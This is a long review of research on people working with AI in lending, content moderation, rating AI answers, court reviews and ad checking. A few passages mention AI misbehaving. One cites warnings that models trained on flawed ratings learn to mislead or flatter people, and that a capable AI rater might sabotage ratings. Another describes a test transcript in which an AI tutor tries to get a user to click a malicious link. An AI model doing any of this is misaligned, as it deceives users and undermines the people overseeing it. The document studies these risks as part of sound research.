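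Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found a similar pattern in an experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators given either extensive information or explanations alone added nothing to the machine's decisions, but those given both reduced the default rate below the machine's. The explanations led them to connect the highlighted factors with others they had overlooked.

The main improvement in *The Power of Disagreement* was fewer refusals of creditworthy applicants, while approvals of people who later defaulted didn't rise significantly. Lu considers this a gain in fairness because a wrongful refusal harms the applicant. But it is also simply a gain in accuracy, and it doesn't show that different groups were treated more equally. The experiment with Zhang gives more direct evidence of that, because the gap between men and women shrank.

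People seem to need something to check the model against. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) gave 150 loan specialists simplified versions of real applications that contained no useful information beyond what an AI score already captured. Some specialists saw no AI output, some saw the score itself, and some saw only whether it was above 30%, 50% or 70%. They earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct decision, whether they approved a good loan or refused a bad one, so the right threshold was 50%.

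Specialists who saw only whether the score was above 50% were 6 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI. They were also 4 points more accurate and decided about 7% faster than those who saw the full score, because having less information gave them fewer ways to misuse it.

Even so, the 4-point gain closed only 40% of the gap between the specialists' decisions and those of a perfect reasoner. The specialists had no useful information of their own, so a perfect reasoner would have followed the AI, and the AI alone would have been about 6 points more accurate than the best group. The researchers also set a single correct threshold through the bonus. A bank would have to choose its own threshold before it could show officers a useful yes or no.

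### Random checks at LendingClub

Loan officers normally choose which applications to examine closely, and those applications may be riskier from the start. Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Second Opinions* by using data from LendingClub, a US online lending platform that randomly selects some borrowers for human verification after an algorithm has assessed them. They compared borrowers whom a person had checked with unchecked borrowers who had identical recorded credit profiles.

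Borrowers who went through verification paid higher interest rates. The human adjustments also helped predict who would default, beyond what the algorithm's rates predicted. Higher rates can themselves cause defaults, so Woo and colleagues used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding to separate this effect from reviewers' ability to identify riskier borrowers. They conclude that reviewers had mostly identified riskier borrowers, although some of the rate increase may have been extra caution.

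Woo and colleagues attribute the improvement to people interpreting the same information differently from the algorithm. But the reviewers may also have learned new facts. According to an article from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, LendingClub staff would contact employers to confirm that applicants had the jobs they claimed. This contextual information could well have improved the prediction.

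Verification also changed who got a loan. According to LendingClub's figures for nine months of 2012 in PBS's *How to rate the risks of peer to peer lending*, only about 60% of the borrowers it selected for verification supplied satisfactory evidence. Another 10% withdrew, and LendingClub removed the other 30%. Those who passed paid more to borrow than similar borrowers whom nobody had checked, although one would expect them to be safer. The reviewers may have found subtler problems, or LendingClub may have selected some of these borrowers because they already looked risky in ways that the matching missed. The evidence that people improved on the algorithm is therefore suggestive, but weaker than if LendingClub had selected every borrower for verification at random.

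### Where the lender's values come from

Most of these gains come from better prediction. An officer who learns that a borrower's family will help can raise the estimated chance of repayment, but repayment is worth the same to the lender as before. Judgment, in the economists' sense, means deciding how much a good loan is worth compared with a bad one. The lender's decision sets the threshold, so officers don't need to weigh the two again for each applicant.

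Lenders set much of the standard for a good decision in advance. The Zhejiang company's AI recommends refusal when an applicant's risk exceeds the level in company policy, and the car lenders gave underwriters written guidelines, which Jansen and colleagues reproduce. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) say that for credit institutions, a good decision is at least profitable, unlikely to end in default, and lawful. Non-discrimination and other ethical standards may matter too. Officers can apply all of these criteria, but if each officer chose how much fairness matters, they would treat similar applicants differently.

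The trade-credit lenders who accepted late payments to win orders come closest to exercising judgment, because they seem to have valued something the model ignored. But if a company can estimate what future orders are worth, it can include that value when it calculates each credit limit. It needs a person mainly when the value of a particular customer is hard to state beforehand.

Officers also bring values that their employers don't want. An officer who approves a loan to catch up with colleagues is weighing the outcomes by their own interests, and one who favours a borrower from home may be doing the same. Another study on Lu's research page, *Human-Algorithmic Bias*, found that microloan evaluators favoured women partly because of beliefs about repayment and partly from simple preference. The preference was a value in the strict sense, but nobody had chosen it as policy. In simulations,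 removing either the belief-based or the preference-based bias made lending fairer and more profitable.

Some goals, such as supporting businesses in a neglected area, could justify lower profits. A wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant, so a lender that counts only its own profits will give that harm too little weight. Managers or regulators can decide how much weight such goals and harms should get and apply the same rule to everyone. Officers would still be useful for noticing unusual applicants the rule doesn't cover, and some laws restrict fully automated credit decisions anyway.

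### Predicting what managers will decide

If managers' discretion follows a regular pattern, a machine can learn it. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers versus Machines*, tested this on 37,449 risk ratings of 4,414 business customers at a large US commercial bank from 2010 to 2018. A scorecard first rated each customer from 1, the safest, to 15. A manager then reviewed the rating and could change it. Most changes were towards higher risk.

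Relatively simple machine-learning algorithms reproduced the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy. The customers' finances mattered most, but managers also considered softer factors, such as how well the business was run. Their judgments varied by manager and by industry. Most rating changes involved customers in the middle of the risk range.

The result shows that much of what looked like intuition was regular enough to copy. The algorithms still depended on people, because their inputs included soft information about borrowers. Somebody has to visit the business and assess its management before an algorithm can weigh that assessment. The accuracy figure also may not hold for new customers. The average customer had about eight ratings, so an algorithm may do well partly because its data already included managers' ratings of the same business.

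The study also can't show whether the managers were predicting or judging. An algorithm that copies their ratings will also copy the knowledge, values and mistakes behind them. If managers consistently gave better ratings to businesses that the bank wanted to support, the algorithm would learn to do the same without anyone stating the goal. Harding and Vasconcelos mention such goals as a reason not to call every departure from the scorecard a bias.

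The researchers didn't test whether the managers' changes made the ratings more accurate, because they left defaults out of the analysis. The most valuable human decisions could be among the few that the algorithms failed to reproduce. The better group of bail judges had its advantage in the part of their decisions that a model of their behaviour couldn't predict. At the bank, an algorithm with a 5% error rate would fail to reproduce about 1,900 ratings. But the data contain only 359 defaults, so if these ratings were typical, they would include about 18 defaults, too few to show whether the managers had been right.

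## Content moderators and the rules they apply

Content moderators decide whether posts break an online platform's rules, and unlike lenders, they seldom find out whether they were right. Some decisions depend on a fact that can be checked, such as whether an account belongs to the celebrity it names. But whether a joke about a religion counts as hate speech depends on how people interpret the rule. A model that estimates the probability of a violation mostly predicts what a careful reviewer would decide, and its "accuracy" is how often it agrees with human verdicts.

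### Four levels of judgment

People can exercise judgment over a platform's content at four levels. They write the policy, set the thresholds for enforcing it, rule on individual posts, and hear users' appeals.

Writing the policy means deciding which harms matter. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) turned Google's rules on election misinformation into instructions for a language model. The rules forbid false claims of widespread fraud in "certain past elections". Someone at Google had to choose which elections the rules cover, and reviewers can't make that choice while judging individual posts.

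The threshold for dismissing a comment largely determines how much reviewers have to read. Thomas and colleagues at Google tested a model that screened comments for violent extremism before people saw them. The model could dismiss 86% of the harmless comments while passing 95% of the violations to reviewers, but only 55% while passing 99%. At 99%, reviewers would read about three times as many harmless comments to see four more of every hundred violations.

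Platforms also make this choice, less visibly, when they decide how many moderators to assign to each language. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a system in which AI selects tweets for people to review. About 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most exposure to hateful tweets in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result. A platform that staffs both languages equally therefore accepts more hate speech in Arabic, even if no one intended this.

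Policy writers have already weighed most of the harms before a reviewer opens a post, so the reviewer mainly has to interpret the rule and find out what the post means. "Shoot that dirtbag horse!" might be a threat or a remark about a video game, and Google's reviewers could check the surrounding conversation to tell which. On appeal, the user can also supply context. The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's decisions, argues in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that users should be able to explain that a post was satire or condemned what it showed.

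### How often moderators disagree

If human verdicts are the standard, their consistency matters. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found only two studies that had measured it directly, both on large Reddit forums moderated by volunteers. Two moderators judging the same comment disagreed 23% of the time in one study and 13% in the other. Moderators' verdicts differed from what had actually happened to the comments 28% and 26% of the time, respectively.

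These disagreement rates limit how well any model can score. Suppose each moderator departs from the team's usual view independently and equally often. If two moderators disagree in 23% of cases, each departs from the usual view in about 13%. If they disagree in 13% of cases, each departs in about 7%. A model that always gave the team's usual view would therefore match a single moderator's verdict in only 87–93% of cases, and an evaluator would count the rest as errors.

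Koshy and colleagues built a tool, also called Venire, that makes use of the disagreement among moderators. A model learns from a forum's moderation log how each moderator tends to vote. When it predicts that the team would split on a new case, it recommends a panel, which decides by majority vote. In one version of the design, moderators can't see the existing votes until they have cast their own. Venire uses its predictions to bring more people into the hard cases, whereas the obvious use of a model that has learned a bank manager's discretion is to replace the manager.

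In simulations on a large set of comments rated for toxicity, sending a third of cases to a panel gave nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. With a real forum rule and a smaller set of labels from paid online workers, 60% of cases had to go to a panel to achieve this. The tool makes decisions more consistent, which matters to users, who resent losing a post while a similar one stays up. It can't show that the majority is right, and Koshy and colleagues cite the objection that majority votes can entrench the views of dominant social groups.

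### Google's tests of model and reviewer

Thomas and colleagues tested PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, on 50,000 English comments that Google's reviewers had already judged. The reviewers had found that 40,000 comments broke one of four policies, on hate speech, violent extremism, harassment or election misinformation, and that 10,000 broke none. The researchers gave the model the text of each policy and a few examples. Its verdicts matched the reviewers' on about 90–91% of comments for the first three policies and 98% for election misinformation.

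They then proposed five ways of combining the model with reviewers.

| Use of the model | Who gives the verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filtering: dismiss clearly harmless posts | The model for those, people for the rest | Dismissed 55–98% of harmless comments while passing on 99% of violations |
| Rapid escalation: act at once on clear violations | The model for those, people for the rest | Caught 49–99.7% of violations, with 95% of its flags correct |
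| Autonomous rating | The model | Agreed with people on 90–98% of comments |
| Validation: flag human verdicts that may be wrong | People, by majority vote | Flagged 7.4% of verdicts |
| Assistance: highlight the words that matter | One person | Improved reviewers' accuracy in a live pilot |

The 90% comes from a test in which half of the comments broke the policy. Google later tried the model on a queue of user-reported posts, where only about 10% did. For hate speech, the model caught 95% of violations in that test and wrongly flagged 13% of harmless comments. If those rates held in a queue of 1,000 reports with 100 violations, it would flag 95 posts correctly and 114 wrongly. More than half of its flags would be mistakes by the reviewers' standard, compared with 12% in the balanced test. Newer models would probably do better, but a larger share of their flags would also be wrong in a queue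 with fewer violations.

In the first of the live pilot's two parts, the model judged 2,700 reported posts over 30 days without affecting what happened to them. Google could have let it dismiss 41.5% of the queue while still sending reviewers 95.1% of the violations. For every 1,000 reports, that would have saved 415 reviews and missed about five violations. Whether the saved time justifies missing those violations depends on how serious they are, since a death threat matters more than an insult.

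In the second part, the model highlighted words in the post that were relevant to its prediction. Reviewers who had volunteered for the feature judged more than 500 posts with it over two weeks. Compared with the same reviewers' work in the previous two weeks, recall (the share of violations they caught) rose by 9 percentage points and precision (the share of their removals that were correct) rose by 11, but they took no less time.

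These are large gains, but there was no comparison group, so a change in the posts or in the reviewers' habits could explain some of them. Answers were scored against Google's own quality checks. The pilot's results also don't include the model's score alone on the same posts, so it's unclear whether reviewers with highlights did better than the model.

### Flagging errors and showing a verdict first

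Validation and assistance both use the model to improve human verdicts, but they differ in whether reviewers see its output before deciding. In validation, the reviewer decides without seeing it. If the model disagrees with enough confidence, the post goes to more reviewers, and the majority of reviewers decides. In assistance, the reviewer sees the model's verdict first, so it can influence every decision, including those the reviewer would have got right alone.

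Google's figures show why this difference matters. Thomas and colleagues reassessed 400 comments on which the model and the original reviewer had disagreed, 100 for each policy.

| Policy | Model right | Reviewer right | Not enough context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 49% | 43% | 8% |
| Harassment | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| Election misinformation | 43% | 52% | 5% |
| Violent extremism | 34% | 50% | 16% |

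When the model and the reviewer disagreed, the model was right about 42% of the time and the reviewer about 47%, after weighting by how often each kind of disagreement occurred. A reviewer who always deferred to the model would therefore have done slightly worse than one who ignored it. Still, mistakes were far more common among the disagreements than among the original labels as a whole. In a separate check of those labels, the researchers thought at most 2% of the violations and 8% of the harmless comments were mislabelled. If second reviewers had caught every real error among the 5,896 disagreements, they would have corrected about 2,500 of 80,000 verdicts. These numbers are rough because the researchers were not trained moderators and could not see the surrounding conversation.

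Validation can't find mistakes that the model and the reviewer share, because nobody rechecks the posts they agree on. Goldberg-Stein's check of lung scans had the same gap. To catch these mistakes, a platform would also need to send a random sample of the agreed verdicts for a second review.

Showing reviewers the model's verdict first can also inflate its measured accuracy when accuracy means agreement with people. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 paid online workers labelled texts in tasks where several answers can be reasonable. Some saw a language model's suggested labels. They worked no faster, but they became more confident and adopted the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. When the researchers used those labels to grade the model, its score went up.

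A platform that measures a model's accuracy by how often reviewers agree with it could be misled if it shows them the model's decisions. Suppose reviewers working alone agree with the model on 85 of 100 posts. Once they can see the model's decisions, they change five of the other 15 to match. The model's measured accuracy rises to 90%, although the model hasn't changed and nobody knows whether the five changes were improvements.

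Direct experiments on automation bias in working moderators are scarce. Schroeder and colleagues tested crowdworkers, who have different jobs and training. *Power Echoes* (2026), which studies moderation of conflicts between people of unequal power, cites earlier research in which moderators relied too much on algorithmic suggestions. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), Calabrese, Neves and colleagues recruited real moderators, which they note is rare in published research, but mainly measured speed. Structured explanations of why a post might break the rules cut decision time by 7.4%, while moderators often ignored generic ones. These studies don't establish how often professional moderators abandon a correct verdict because a model disagrees, which the mammography experiments measured for radiologists.

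### Rules for when to trust the model

Large platforms handle too many posts for people to review each one, even with assistance. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), people instead write keyword rules in advance to define where they trust the model. The model acts only on posts that match a rule, and the rest go to human review or another system.

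To write a rule, a person searches for a word and reads comments that contain it, along with the model's label for each. They might find that the model is nearly always right to call comments containing "moron" toxic, but confuses threats with talk about games in comments containing "kill". They would then add "moron" to the list and leave "kill" out.

Lai and colleagues randomly assigned 240 online workers to write such rules with different amounts of help, or to write ordinary keyword filters, which report every comment containing a chosen word. On comments similar to the model's training data, the results showed complementarity, because the model limited by people's rules was more precise than the model alone and also beat the ordinary filters. On Reddit comments, which differed from the training data, the rules still improved on the model, but the ordinary filters did better. The method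 needs a model that already works reasonably well on the platform's own posts.

People here mainly corrected model errors, and each correction applied to a whole class of posts at once. They also had time to look at many examples, which a moderator with a long queue does not. However, the greater precision applies only to posts that match a rule, and somebody still has to find the violations that don't match any. Keyword rules also go out of date as users invent new spellings.

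Software can do some of this sorting too. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a second model that learns to predict from a language model's output when the verdict is likely to be wrong, and sends a post to a person when the expected cost of the error exceeds the cost of a review. The people who run such a system set those two costs, which is judgment in the economists' sense. The system then applies that judgment to every post without anyone weighing the harms again.

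### Meta's change in 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is shifting its people from reviewing individual posts to working on the rules. On 19 March 2026 it announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its content enforcement, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that it would reduce its use of the outside firms that supply human moderators.

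According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people will continue to write the policies, train and evaluate the models, measure performance, and make the most complex and consequential decisions. Those decisions include reports to the police and final rulings on appeals against disabled accounts. It says users can still appeal other decisions, but doesn't say that a person will hear those appeals.

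heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report from June that language models had already taken over about half of human review requests. Meta planned for AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for some kinds of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources expected this to save billions of dollars a year and described cost as the main motive. Meta denies that cost is the main motive.

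Meta defends the change by saying that in its tests the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. It says it compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, so "fewer mistakes" seems to mean that the models agree with these experts more often than ordinary reviewers do. This is a sensible test of whether to replace ordinary reviewers. But an average can hide much worse results in some languages or on some subjects, and a 13% reduction means little without the original error rate. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, co-chairs of the Oversight Board, welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material. They urged Meta to publish its test results and regularly audit the models' actual performance.

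Some employees think Meta is rolling out AI moderation too fast. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites an insider who said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid change. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that staff told the Guardian in November that layoffs had left "skeleton teams". They said that the models missed nuance, especially outside English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

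*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Meta denies any political bias. The count could have risen partly because more people knew to contact the group, and it doesn't separate wrongful takedowns from justified ones. The staff accounts and Meta's averages could both be right, because a system can make fewer mistakes overall but more in the nuanced cases that reach these employees.

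### When a model learns from old decisions

Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online. These decisions are a good source of hard cases, but they also include the reviewers' mistakes. To test how far such mistakes spread, Thomas and colleagues showed PaLM 2 five similar past comments with their verdicts before it judged a new one. When they reversed one of the five verdicts, the model's agreement with reviewers fell from 91% to 89% on hate speech and from 98% to 94% on election misinformation.

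Past moderation decisions don't settle new questions, but a language model can apply a rule that somebody wrote this morning. Thomas and colleagues count this as one of its main advantages, because policy staff can change enforcement without waiting for engineers to retrain a model. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that people have to keep deliberating, hearing appeals and interpreting what a community values because AI "can only look backward". This overstates the limitation, since people can add new judgment through the written policy.

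But the people who write the policy need to know that it has a gap. Koshy and colleagues cite interviews in which moderators said they developed their guidelines over time, often after an incident that made them ask what they should allow. Those incidents came up in ordinary review, so if people stop doing it, the policy writers lose much of that information.

Suppose a group of users adopts an innocent phrase as an insult against a minority. The model finds no violation and leaves the posts up. Some targets report them, but a pre-filter based on the same model dismisses the reports. No reviewer sees the posts, so no new verdict enters the training data. The next version of the model has the same gap, and the measured error rate stays low.

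A platform can avoid this by having people judge a random sample of posts and dismissed reports every week without seeing the model's predictions. The sample would reveal new kinds of violation and provide fresh labels. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues suggests that if reviewers saw the predictions first, many of their labels would repeat them. The next model would then learn from its predecessor's predictions, recorded as human judgments.

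In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) write that people's work in moderation has already moved from deciding cases to measuring the system. (All three work at Meta, and Aayush Agarwal is a different person from Nikhil Agarwal, who led the X-ray experiment.) They point out that these people share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they measure. If they all misread a policy in the same way, the audit will look good and few appeals will succeed despite the error.

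### What European transparency data can measure

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain each moderation decision to the affected user and to file the explanation, called a statement of reasons, in a public database. Platforms must also publish regular reports on their use of automation. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first reports to follow a common template, which covered the second half of 2025. The eight largest social media platforms filed 630 million statements in those six months.

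The data don't reliably show even how much platforms automate. TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated. X marked almost none as automated, although it acted on posts nearly instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but classified no decisions in the database as fully automated.

The accuracy figures that platforms report are harder still to interpret.

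| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| YouTube (user content) | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

A system can miss most violations and still be almost perfectly accurate, because most posts are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 posts break the rules, a system that removes nothing is 99% accurate. Facebook's recall implies that its systems missed nearly half of the violations. YouTube's recall is so low that the company may have calculated it differently from the others. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison note that the law doesn't define accuracy. A platform may base it on a fresh review of a sample, or on the share of decisions that users didn't get overturned. In the second case, the platform can raise its accuracy figure by granting fewer appeals.

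Successful appeals show the minimum share of a platform's removals that were mistakes. If a platform removes a million posts and later restores 47,000 because it accepts that the removals were wrong, at least 4.7% of its removals were mistakes by its own standard. This minimum holds however few people appeal, but the true share could be higher because many users never appeal and reviewers may wrongly reject those who do. The count must exclude posts restored for other reasons, such as new context from the user or a change of policy.

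The number of reversals doesn't measure how well people review appeals, because it also depends on how many users appeal. In a hypothetical example, two platforms each wrongly remove 100,000 posts. On the first, users appeal 10% of the removals, and careful reviewers restore 90% of those posts, or 9,000. On the second, users appeal half of the removals, and careless reviewers restore only 30% of those posts, or 15,000. The second platform reports more corrected mistakes, although its reviewers wrongly reject 70% of appeals. The published data also contain no statements of reasons for harmful posts that platforms left up.

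A platform could check its appeal reviews by having new reviewers judge a sample of past appeals without knowing the outcome. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison suggest this for appeals that users won, to find out how many of those reversals corrected a mistake. Sampling appeals that users lost would be at least as useful, because it would show how often reviewers let a wrong removal stand.

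## People checking AI answers and approving AI actions

Companies that build AI models also depend on people to judge which of their models' answers are good. During training, paid raters score or compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. If raters repeatedly make the same error, the model learns it. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task on a computer step by step, the user may have to approve each risky step before it happens. A careless approval affects only that step.

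In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn that if raters can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good, training will reward both. A model can then learn to mislead or flatter people.

### Values and facts in one rating

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and a rater compares two answers. One is a short yes, and the other is a long no with many warnings. The rater may prefer the short answer because of their values, such as a liking for brevity or a view that excessive caution does more harm than a small risk. But they may also wrongly believe that the medicines are safe together. The developer records only which answer the rater chose, so a model trained on this rating learns the factual mistake along with the preference.

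Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect people to remain necessary, partly because people are right by definition about human preferences. That is true when people say what they themselves want, but a paid rater usually judges on behalf of other users, so the rating is partly a prediction and can be wrong. Their other reasons are that AI raters may have weaknesses that people don't share, and that a sufficiently capable AI rater might sabotage the ratings. Even if AI does all the rating during training, they expect people to write the principles it applies and to check its work.

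Fact-checking can also involve values. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, raters could mark a sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, among other options. The researchers then counted every label except "accurate" as inaccurate. Their decision to treat unsupported claims the same as false ones was a judgment in the economists' sense, and they made it once for all the sentences.

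### Dividing answers by the AI's confidence

The experiment used 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI fact-checker broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The fact-checker's confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict. Careful human raters had supplied the correct verdicts.

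The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers, not selected for fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy. This is the same idea as dividing chest X-rays between the radiologist and the AI, and here it produced complementarity. The gain is small because people decided only 15% of the cases. It may also be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

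### Evidence with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the fact-checker could help people with the 280 sentences on which its confidence was low. They gave nine groups different parts of its output and compared them with an unaided group. The table shows accuracy on those sentences for most of the forms of help they tried.

| Shown to the reviewer | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
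|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse |
| Arguments for two opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

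Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the quotations helped people when the AI was right, but made them less accurate than unaided reviewers when it was wrong. These effects largely offset each other. Only the quotations without a verdict clearly raised accuracy across all 280 sentences, to 73.3%. The quotations may have helped even when the AI's verdict was wrong, because the AI could find the right page and then misread it.

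The mammography experiments showed that a drop in accuracy after wrong advice doesn't by itself prove that people trusted the AI too much. The case for automation bias is stronger here because the AI was less accurate than the reviewers on these sentences, so someone who always adopted its verdict would have done worse than someone who ignored it.

The researchers next collected enough ratings from people shown the quotations to take majority votes. Combined with the AI's verdicts on the confident cases, these votes gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when people had worked unaided. However, this round was open to everyone from the earlier ones, so many participants may have had practice. In a final round, individual workers reached 82.7% without help, and dividing the cases between the AI and unaided workers gave 90.3%, so part of the gain to 91.3% may have come from practice. In that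 final round, the quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and showing workers the full output with verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

### Suggested answers and smaller tasks

A broader test, which Rishub Jain also directed, found much less complementarity. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions to GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and to 420 online workers. Some questions required specialist knowledge or a web search, some required reading a long story, and some required judging whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously.

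On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the workers' majority vote 49.9%. Dividing the questions between the AI and the workers by confidence reached 69.3% at best, a gain of about four questions, which could easily be chance. The workers were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect division could have reached nearly 78%, but the AI's confidence was not accurate enough to identify those questions. On the transcripts, where the aim was to detect deception, its confidence had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than chance.

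Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of assistance on questions where the AI model's confidence was lowest. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, the model split the question into parts and answered them. People helped with the parts where the model reported less than 80% confidence, and the model then combined everything into a final answer.

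| Method | Accuracy when the AI alone was right (46 questions) | Accuracy when it was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People unaided | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Even then, people adopted one of the suggestions 61% of the time, which Xu and colleagues interpret as over-reliance.

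That interpretation needs some qualification. Of the answers people adopted when the AI was wrong, 22% were correct, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes right when the model's usual answer wasn't. People therefore repeated a wrong suggestion in about 48% of responses, not 61%. They also did no worse than unaided people on these questions, so this wouldn't count as over-reliance by the definition Jain and colleagues used. Unaided people got four out of five of these questions wrong, so a bad suggestion could turn few correct answers into wrong ones. The published margins of error are also wide enough that the difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

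Still, the suggestions barely helped people catch the AI's errors, which is a reviewer's job. The suggestions helped most when they made an answer quick to check, for instance by pointing to a detail in a long story. On tedious questions, people seemed to use them to avoid the work.

Splitting questions into parts had no clear effect on average because large gains and losses offset each other. It helped with questions that required looking up several separate facts. It did badly on graduate-level science questions, where only one of 12 final answers was right, compared with half for unaided people. It also failed on all 17 deception questions. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split the question about this transcript into ten smaller ones about weeds, plants and keeping cats away. None was about whether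 the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so reviewers had no chance to correct the error.

### Debt cases in a Los Angeles court

People and AI worked together better in an experiment on default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. The Los Angeles Superior Court receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

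The researchers built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the documents prove the date of the last payment. For each part of a requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites passages in the case file. The software first confirms that each quotation appears in the file, and the reviewer can open the page with the passage highlighted.

Sixty-six law students each had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly gave half the students the assistant, which raised their accuracy on the average requirement by 5.3 percentage points and made them 26% faster. Students with the assistant were also more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three points. Worledge and colleagues didn't find this lead statistically significant, so the experiment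 only suggests that the students improved on the assistant.

Accuracy is also a weak measure here because most requirements were satisfied. The published rates imply roughly these totals for 1,428 checks, of which 89 involved a real defect:

| Reviewer | Errors | Missed defects | Wrong objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 165 | 22 | 143 |
| Assistant alone | 104 | Not reported | Not reported |
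| Students with the assistant | 90 | 14 | 76 |
| Someone who approves everything | 89 | 89 | 0 |

Approving everything unread would have been as accurate as the best group, but it would have missed every defect. The assistant helped mainly by halving the number of wrong objections, and students who used it also missed fewer defects. How much this matters depends on the harm from each kind of error, since a missed defect can cost someone part of their wages, while a wrong objection delays a debt collector.

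The court experiment seems to contradict the fact-checking one, in which people did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning. The difference probably comes mostly from which cases people reviewed. Jain and colleagues gave them only the cases where the AI was least confident, and it was only 60% accurate on those. The law students saw every kind of case, and the assistant was right about 93% of the time, so following it usually helped. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though some accepted wrong recommendations that unaided students had avoided.

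The citations probably helped too, because checking a date on a highlighted page is much quicker than finding it among about 55 pages. The assistant saved 30–34% of the time on four requirements that involved searching through evidence, but only 18% on tracing who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning. A case file also contains everything the reviewer needs to decide whether the documents prove a date, whereas a web search can miss the page that would settle a claim.

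Both groups of students had the same checklist of separate requirements and the same time limit, so these cannot explain the difference between the groups. They may explain why even the unaided students did better than the court, whose staff have less time per case and no such checklist. The court had rejected none of 92 randomly chosen requests, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. With only four minutes per case, court staff might benefit more from the assistant, or they might stop opening the citations.

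### Accepted findings in AI-made advertisements

Acceptance rates can make reviewers look too trusting when they aren't. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) studied how five employees of a company that generates video advertisements checked its output. An AI judge compared each scene with photographs of the product and reported possible errors, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers. Reviewers accepted 75% of its findings about products. On a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing the judge's output, only 46% of the scenes it flagged were defective.

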